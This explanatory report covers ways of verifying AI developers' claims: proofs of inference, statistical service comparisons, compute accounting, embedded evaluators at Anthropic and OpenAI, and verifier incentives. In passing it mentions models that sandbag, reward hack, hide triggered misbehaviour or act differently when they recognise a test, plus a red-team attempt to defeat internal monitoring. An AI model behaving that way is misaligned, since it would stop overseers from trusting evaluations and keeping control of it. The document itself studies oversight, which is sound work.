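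The prototype is still far from covering a normal conversation. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains that each proof in the main test checked only that the first token after the prompt was the committed model's highest-scoring choice. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, but the request and reply together could not exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Some of the hacking tests that verifiers run use 100 million tokens.

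FlashProve proves the result of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Commercial services usually use floating-point numbers, which are rounded differently, so an honest service could give a reply that does not match the proof. Most services also choose tokens partly at random. They would have to prove that they drew the random numbers fairly, because otherwise a dishonest provider could keep drawing until it got the reply it wanted.

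Because the proof comes after the reply, a customer might act on a tampered answer before discovering the problem. But the delay also lets the customer see the reply before deciding whether to demand a proof, so the provider cannot know in advance which replies it will have to prove. If the provider used the wrong model for 1% of requests, 300 random demands would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times the ordinary GPU time, so proving even 1% of requests would add 72% to 94% to the computing bill.

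The mathematics can be relied on only if the software implements it correctly. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol has its intended properties. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Someone has to compare them by hand, because a faulty checker could accept a false proof.

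Customers also need to know that the commitment belongs to the model the verifier tested. In *NanoZK* (2026), the checker compares the commitment with the "announced model identity". If only the provider announces that identity, the proof shows only that the provider used the model it announced. The verifier should therefore publish the commitment in its own report.

Techniques that need less computation give less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals randomly chosen parts. Committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof for a model of the same size took 388 seconds. The random sample could miss a small change to the computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses compact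 hashes of a model's activations. A checker with its own copy of the weights can recompute these hashes, so the technique suits openly published models.

Anthropic suggests that a provider could also prove that it tried something and failed. For example, a company might show that a named model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. This would rule out a skipped search or a weaker model. The search could still have missed flaws if the instructions were poor or the model held back.

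### Comparing replies from two services

A statistical comparison needs no cooperation from the provider. The verifier sends the same prompts to the model it tested and to the public service, collects several replies to each prompt, and checks whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao and colleagues use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Let k be the number of positions at which two replies contain the same token. The distance between the sets is

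D = (average k within the reference replies) + (average k within the service's replies) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, replies should match across the sets about as often as they match within each one, so D should be close to zero.

Suppose a verifier asks for a two-word description of the sea and collects four replies from each source. Here, each word counts as one token.

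| Tested model | Public service |
|---|---|
| calm water | cold water |
| calm water | cold waves |
| calm waves | cold waves |
| calm ocean | cold ocean |

There are six pairs within the tested model's replies. All six share the first word and one also shares the second, which makes seven matches and an average of 7/6. The service's replies have the same average. Of the 16 pairs that take one reply from each source, five share the second word and none shares the first, for an average of 5/16. So

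D = 7/6 + 7/6 − 2 × 5/16 ≈ 1.71

To find out whether 1.71 is unusual, the verifier pools the eight replies and calculates D for every way of dividing them into two groups of four. There are 35 ways, and the real division gives the largest D. If the sources were identical, this would happen about once in 35 times, or about 3% of the time. Under the usual 5% threshold, the verifier would conclude that the service differs from the tested model.

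Real comparisons use much more text. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. The test detected a typical distortion, such as compression or watermarking, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It was better at detecting when a provider had substituted a different model, although it missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

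Each check in the 2024 survey cost less than a dollar. With the 5% threshold used in the simulations, the test would flag one or two of 31 honest services by chance, so chance cannot explain 11 flags. The results do not show why the services differed or whether the changes did any harm. They are also more than two years old, and the services may have changed since.

The main difficulty with a closed model is getting a trustworthy reference. The verifier can save the model's replies during testing and later compare them with replies from the public service, but it must use the same settings each time. A new system prompt, for instance, could produce a large difference even if the weights were identical.

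A dishonest provider could also recognise the verifier's account or prompts and send those requests to the tested model while giving other customers a cheaper one. The verifier can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and changing its prompts. It would still probably miss a model altered to misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase. Finding no difference is therefore weaker evidence than a matching hash.

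### Checking how a developer trained a model

Proofs about replies do not show where a model came from. A verifier may want to confirm that the developer used the training data it declared, particularly if the verifier searched that data for the cause of a fault, because the developer could have shown the verifier only the harmless part.

A verifier can check by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes hashes of these checkpoints, along with hashes of the data and settings used between them. The verifier then picks some intervals at random and repeats the training from the saved weights. If the result matches the next checkpoint, the developer's account of that interval is probably true. The computation needed depends on how many intervals the verifier repeats.

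The verifier, or hardware it trusts, needs access to the weights and data. GPUs can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to accept near matches, and a developer could hide small changes within that margin. The verifier also has to check the starting model, because every recorded step could be accurate even if the developer had secretly trained that model on something else beforehand.

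Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the weights and data private. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests a proof-of-training system on models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. The proving work it covers took 15.7 seconds per 512-token passage for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. The time grew much more slowly than the size of the model, but a training run on a trillion tokens contains nearly 2 billion such passages. Proving each passage once, one after another, would take about 8,000 years at the largest model's rate. Even with thousands of machines, a verifier would have to check only a sample.

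### Accounting for computing power

A complete proof of one training run would not reveal a second run that the developer did not disclose. To find undisclosed runs, audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on compute accounting, which checks a company's hardware against its declared uses.

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The company records 4.3 million chip-hours spent serving customers, 2.5 million on declared training and 200,000 on repairs and idle time. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours, or nearly 3%, unexplained. The gap might be a measurement error, or the company might have used those hours to train a model it did not declare. They would be too few for the largest training runs but more than enough to remove the safeguards from an existing model.

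A verifier must also establish that the declared uses are real, because a company could hide training by recording it as serving customers. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) suggests that a regulator could use the system's proofs to confirm that hardware was serving a model. 孙 notes, however, that such proofs show only that the declared work took place. They cannot rule out that the company was training another model at the same time. The regulator would still need a reliable count of the chips and an estimate of how much work each can do.

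Chips are hardest to count when a company rents computing power under another firm's name or uses a data centre it never declared. Purchase records, electricity use and inspections could expose a large hidden facility. They would be much less useful against a small team improving a stolen or openly published model, because that work needs far fewer chips.

### One claim from hash to live service

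An earlier example was the claim that version 3.2 of an assistant, sold with its standard filters on, gave usable instructions for fewer than 5 of 500 requests for help making a biological weapon. The table traces that claim from the developer's files to the customer, assuming the developer uses all the available tools.

| Link | Available evidence | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Product to hash | Hashes of the weights, filters, instructions and tools, published before the test | The developer has listed every part that affects the replies |
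| Hash to test | A signed statement from secure hardware that it loaded those files | The chip maker is honest and nobody has broken the hardware |
| Test to finding | A signed record of every request and reply | The specialists wrote good requests and judged the replies well; the model did not behave differently because it recognised a test |
| Finding to publication | A public log | The log includes unfavourable tests |
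| Publication to live service | An attestation or proof with each reply | Customers or their software check it, and it covers the whole system |
| Live service to the rest of the company | Records of computing power | The company has declared all its hardware |

Human judgement is hard to remove from this chain. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave runs a fixed set of questions and calculates the score itself, whereas the biological weapons test depends on specialists. The hardware can record what they asked and what the model answered, but a reader must trust their assessment.

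The developer could also mislead readers of the log by publishing only its best run, since every signature would still be valid. One remedy is to register each test in the log before it starts, so that a missing result is visible. The developer could still run the test privately beforehand if it had the questions, which is another reason for the auditor to keep them secret.

This claim depends on the filters, and a proof that the right weights produced a reply does not show that the filters screened the request first. The developer would have to run the filters in the enclave as well, or prove separately that they ran. It would also have to show that no route to the model bypassed them.

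If the evidence covers the whole system, software can also use it to enforce the claim's expiry condition. When the developer changes a filter, the hash of the live system no longer matches the logged hash, and a customer's software can show a warning. The verifier would need a quick way to review small changes and approve a new hash.

This chain remained largely hypothetical for the leading closed models in late 2026. On 5 November, Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory had plans to deploy FlashProve. A verifier can already use a simpler method by recording a hash of everything it tests, saving a few hundred replies and comparing the live service with them every month.

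## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can identify the model behind a product, but they provide little evidence about how a developer uses unreleased models or whether its staff drew fair conclusions from their own tests. To check those things, a verifier needs access to the company's documents, data and staff. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, began by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports from outside the company in 2025. A year later, some METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

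### Reviewing a company's own risk report

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose. In the first one METR reviewed, from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see the material withheld from the public. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

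METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and found most of the evidence clearly presented. This time the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review. According to METR, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

METR (2026) was much more critical in a review in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would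 probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic's argument covered the danger of AI fully automating research, but not the possibility that AI could add to the same danger long before then by greatly speeding up research.

A reviewer who sees only a company's report relies on the company to include unfavourable facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Their terms also allowed Anthropic to veto publication, and if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones. In this case, Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

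### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the broader goal of assessing the near-term, industry-wide risk of people losing control of frontier AI systems. The pilot began in February 2026 and covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

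METR assessed each company as a whole and planned to repeat the assessments periodically, whether or not anyone had released a new model. This reduces the risk of overlooking unreleased models, because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before customers see it.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents six key facts behind its assessment, drawn from METR's tests of internal and public models, the companies' information and published research. Because the companies controlled these disclosures, the public report may omit damaging details that METR saw.

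The pilot also drew on a three-week exercise in March, in which one METR staff member tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities that reading a risk report would probably not have revealed.

### METR's placement at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR employee-like access. The team also received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

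Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions.

Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. It also says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited publication rights. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeating METR's work would be difficult because another team would need the same confidential data.

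### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concerns the gap that METR noticed in May. If AI does enough of the work of improving AI, each generation of models could help produce a better one sooner. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would leave outsiders less time to notice a danger and respond.

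METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of this work came before Anthropic announced the new access terms in October, so the assessment is an imperfect test of them.

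*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected but could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models itself. It worked from Anthropic's records and from conversations with the company's staff.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

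acceleration = (points gained per month after October 2025) ÷ (points gained per month before)

A model that Anthropic never released is placed on the timeline at the date when most employees could first use it. METR's main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. At that pace, a year brings as much progress as almost 23 months did before.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

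The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier scores understated progress and the true gain was 13 points a year, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, even though recent progress was the same. METR considered this kind of error as one explanation for the lower estimate. Another was that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

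Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, via Scripps News, 2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It does not mention that the finding is limited to well-specified tasks, for which the evidence is strongest.

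METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

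In informal polls, employees gave a much larger figure for their own work, estimating on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company's progress may have sped up much less. If, for example, half the time needed to improve a model is spent waiting for training runs, making the other half 12 times faster would make the whole process only about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

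*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which goes well beyond what METR measured. An index built from tasks with clear answers may not show how well AI can choose which research to pursue.

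### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in research thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

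The public sentence is consistent with the central estimate but leaves out the stated possibility that the true figure was higher. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. Research is moving at twice its old pace, so more progress happens during a delay of that length than it used to.

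This is good evidence that inside access is valuable. A reader of the public report could not have spotted the difference in wording, and METR was able to publish the finding even though it was mildly embarrassing to its host.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

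METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, but not whether METR interpreted the missing evidence well. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than it would like.

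Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for a report about the pace of AI research, but readers cannot tell whether the redacted information was commercially sensitive or merely embarrassing.

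Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had proposed a higher standard in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators are not lying, and should be able to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. They could then also tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close, because a careful reader could interpret its evidence about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment were less able to judge the evidence for themselves. A second evaluator could check METR's interpretation under the same confidentiality terms, but the public would then have to trust both evaluators.

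Cotra also doubts that evaluators should aim for verification yet. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. The dispute over the factor of 2 partly supports her. The claim included a number, but METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The claim would have been checkable if it had specified the index, baseline period and method in advance.

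### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors are narrower than METR's placement at Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table shows the main differences.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
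|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Whether models undermine human control during training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
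| METR: two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; then, under a preliminary agreement, OpenAI's monitoring | Saved versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce: six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, past transcripts and safety-case documents | One report, with no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
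| Goodfire | Problems in training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Lessons as the work continues, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success, and it may also teach the model to cheat. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, so its assessment is more independent than one with a fixed list of tests. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

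Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce states that its staff's access is not comparable to that of an OpenAI employee.

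At least one of the models Transluce will examine is used only inside OpenAI, and Transluce cannot publish results about it. That is a serious gap, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access or redactions. This means the committee can learn of a problem even if the public can't, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

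Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how the gap weakens its conclusions.

The rule on staff conversations is more restrictive. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found other proof, such as server records. The rule is reasonable because people misremember things and a casual remark is weak evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

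Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. This could discourage someone who wants to report a problem discreetly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the assessors appeared to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

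OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

Companies can also legitimately ask for a short delay, because publishing a security flaw before it is repaired could help attackers. In its September principles, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company made a misleading claim, because readers may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

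### How far the bank-examiner comparison holds

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, comparing them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. The comparison helps explain why access matters. Someone who works on site can follow a problem from month to month, learn which records exist and notice changes left out of reports.

METR has less authority over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. A bank examiner works for a government agency that has a legal right to inspect records and can order a bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR and can decline its requests. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic could also end the arrangement, and that METR's staff know this. Gyges overstates the difference in writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison, since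 that takes prosecutors and a court.

Bank examiners report largely in confidence, but their agency can act on what they find. METR has no agency behind it that can give Anthropic orders, so it depends on Anthropic's cooperation and on what it can tell the public. Redactions therefore weaken METR's position more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner's.

METR had earlier said that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight, so some of the criticism is better directed at Anthropic's comparison than at METR's work.

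### Ties, staffing and power

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, and traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. METR confirms that companies have given it tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

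METR criticised Anthropic's survey in May and the company's public wording in November. An evaluator beholden to the company might have avoided such criticism. But in both reviews, as in October 2025, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Those judgements may all have been correct. They do not show what METR would do if it thought its host was running an unacceptable risk.

Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees can monitor a company with thousands. For the November assessment, METR interviewed less than 1% of Anthropic's staff. Companies have opened more of their records, which weakens METR staff's earlier argument that companies' reluctance to give access limited outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity did. AI can help read the records, and METR used most of the free tokens it got from Anthropic for data analysis, but this probably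 meant relying partly on Anthropic's models to examine Anthropic.

A small team can answer a narrow question well. METR needed only the private report and the right data to challenge the statement about the factor of 2. Checking that nothing was wrong anywhere in Anthropic would take far more people.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic set out the terms of the placement. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of the complaint about power, because METR can now tell the public when the company withholds evidence, though it still cannot make the company hand over records. Gyges would prefer a legal agreement that gave an established auditor enforceable powers of oversight as well as the right to publish.

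## Who pays verifiers and what keeps them honest

Gyges would like an established auditor to oversee Anthropic, but in late 2026 few organisations could do that job. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's new law requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. The groups closest to being such a profession are small, and most depend on money from donors, governments or the companies they check.

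### The small market for checking frontier models

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The table combines their figures for staff and budgets with the main ways each kind of verifier earns money.

| Kind of verifier | What it provides | Who pays | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Tests of frontier models and reviews of developers' safety arguments | Mostly donors; some groups also take payments from developers | METR: 21–50 staff; Apollo Research: 15–20 |
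| Government institutes | Tests for their own governments, often shared with developers | Taxpayers | Britain's AISI: over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; the American centre has much less |
| Accounting and security firms | Reports and certificates on security and management | The company under assessment | Large and long established, but the AI share is unclear |
| Specialist testing firms | Attacks on a system's safeguards | Mainly clients and investors | No reliable total |

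METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says it has to compete with developers for staff, so donations help pay for people an AI company might otherwise hire. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), donations helped it recruit researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer.

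Other non-profits have different rules. AVERI, the think tank behind the AAL proposal, accepts donations from developers' employees. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

An evaluator may also have something else to sell. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for employee-level access, on a web page that repeatedly invites readers to try Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Apollo would have trouble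 meeting that condition if a frontier developer became a major Watcher customer.

Audits cost developers little by the industry's standards, so money limits this market less than the number of people who can do the work. If each of the twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 bought one AAL-2 audit a year at the minimum price of $1 million, the total would be $12 million. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a single grant of $22.7 million that the non-profit, which studies trends in AI, received from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

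### The larger market for business AI

Most companies that want an AI system checked have never trained a frontier model. A bank may want to know whether its AI customer-service agent leaks account details, and the agent's supplier may need a certificate to win the bank's business. Verifiers can sell to any company that makes or uses AI products. The market's total size is unclear, partly because verifying AI systems overlaps with ordinary security assessment and consulting.

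Much verification work builds on existing products. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on how a service company protects its customers' data. Desai describes a product that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, jointly offer. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. Other sellers include the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, and specialists such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test whether safeguards withstand attack.

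Product-testing laboratories could enter the market. An employee of one, UL Solutions, co-wrote the AAL proposal. But laboratories normally test a product against a standard, and frontier AI audits still lacked one in September 2026.

Frontier developers also buy conventional security assessments, which can settle some safety claims. A SOC 2 examiner can check whether a company reviews who has access to its servers, but has no established method for deciding whether a model is sandbagging. Experience in business AI therefore does not by itself qualify a firm for frontier work.

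### When honesty costs a verifier business

In the business market, the company under assessment usually chooses and pays its verifier. This "auditee pays" arrangement discourages honesty if a client is likely to leave after a bad report. For a verifier that cares only about money, an honest bad report is worthwhile only if

p × L > B

Honesty pays for a verifier only if pL > B, where p is the chance that someone catches it lying, L is its loss if caught, and B is the business it would lose by being honest. Suppose a developer brings in $1 million of work and an exposed lie would cost the verifier $5 million in fines and lost clients. The chance of exposure must then be above 20% for honesty to pay.

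A strict verifier can lose more than one contract, because other developers may avoid it if it gets a reputation for being strict. A verifier that refuses fees has less to lose, but a non-profit still cannot do the work its donors support if it loses access to future models.

A dishonest verifier is unlikely to be caught in frontier AI because few outsiders can repeat a confidential test. If a verifier falsely reports that it found no dangerous ability, the truth may emerge only after an accident. Even then, the verifier can say that it looked carefully and its methods missed the problem. This may be true, so it is hard to punish dishonest verifiers without also punishing honest ones that were unlucky.

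The formula also treats leniency as a deliberate choice, but fines will not deter auditors who sincerely believe they are being fair. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and auditor, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, until the people they should be criticising are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

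### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer can get a flattering report even when every verifier is honest. Suppose five honest verifiers each have an independent 20% chance of passing a system that ought to fail. A developer that got provisional opinions from all five would have about a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). It could then hire a verifier that gave a pass and not disclose the other opinions.

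Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable verifier. Developers could also be required to disclose every verifier they approached. Otherwise, the public would see one favourable report and have no way of knowing if four other verifiers had doubts.

If there are only three or four competent verifiers, developers can't as easily shop around for a lenient one, but an overseer will also find it harder to punish a verifier, because suspending one could leave several developers without an auditor. Financial regulators have faced a similar difficulty since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron accounting scandal and left four large firms to audit most big companies. A small group of verifiers may also use the same methods and miss the same problems.

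Demand for verification could grow faster than the supply of people competent to do it. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A sudden requirement would reward firms that can produce reports quickly, whether or not they know how to test a model.

Legal risk may also keep good verifiers away from the most dangerous systems. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the verifier, which might have far less money, even if the verifier acted in good faith. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for verifiers that follow accepted practice. They want this protection to be narrow, because otherwise people harmed by a badly checked system might be unable to hold either the developer or the verifier responsible.

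### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. In 1996 a court there ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollutants.

Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the work cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800) at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

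Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years, with these changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work.
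- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported that 93% met the limit for particles in the air, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The table shows how many readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted amount.

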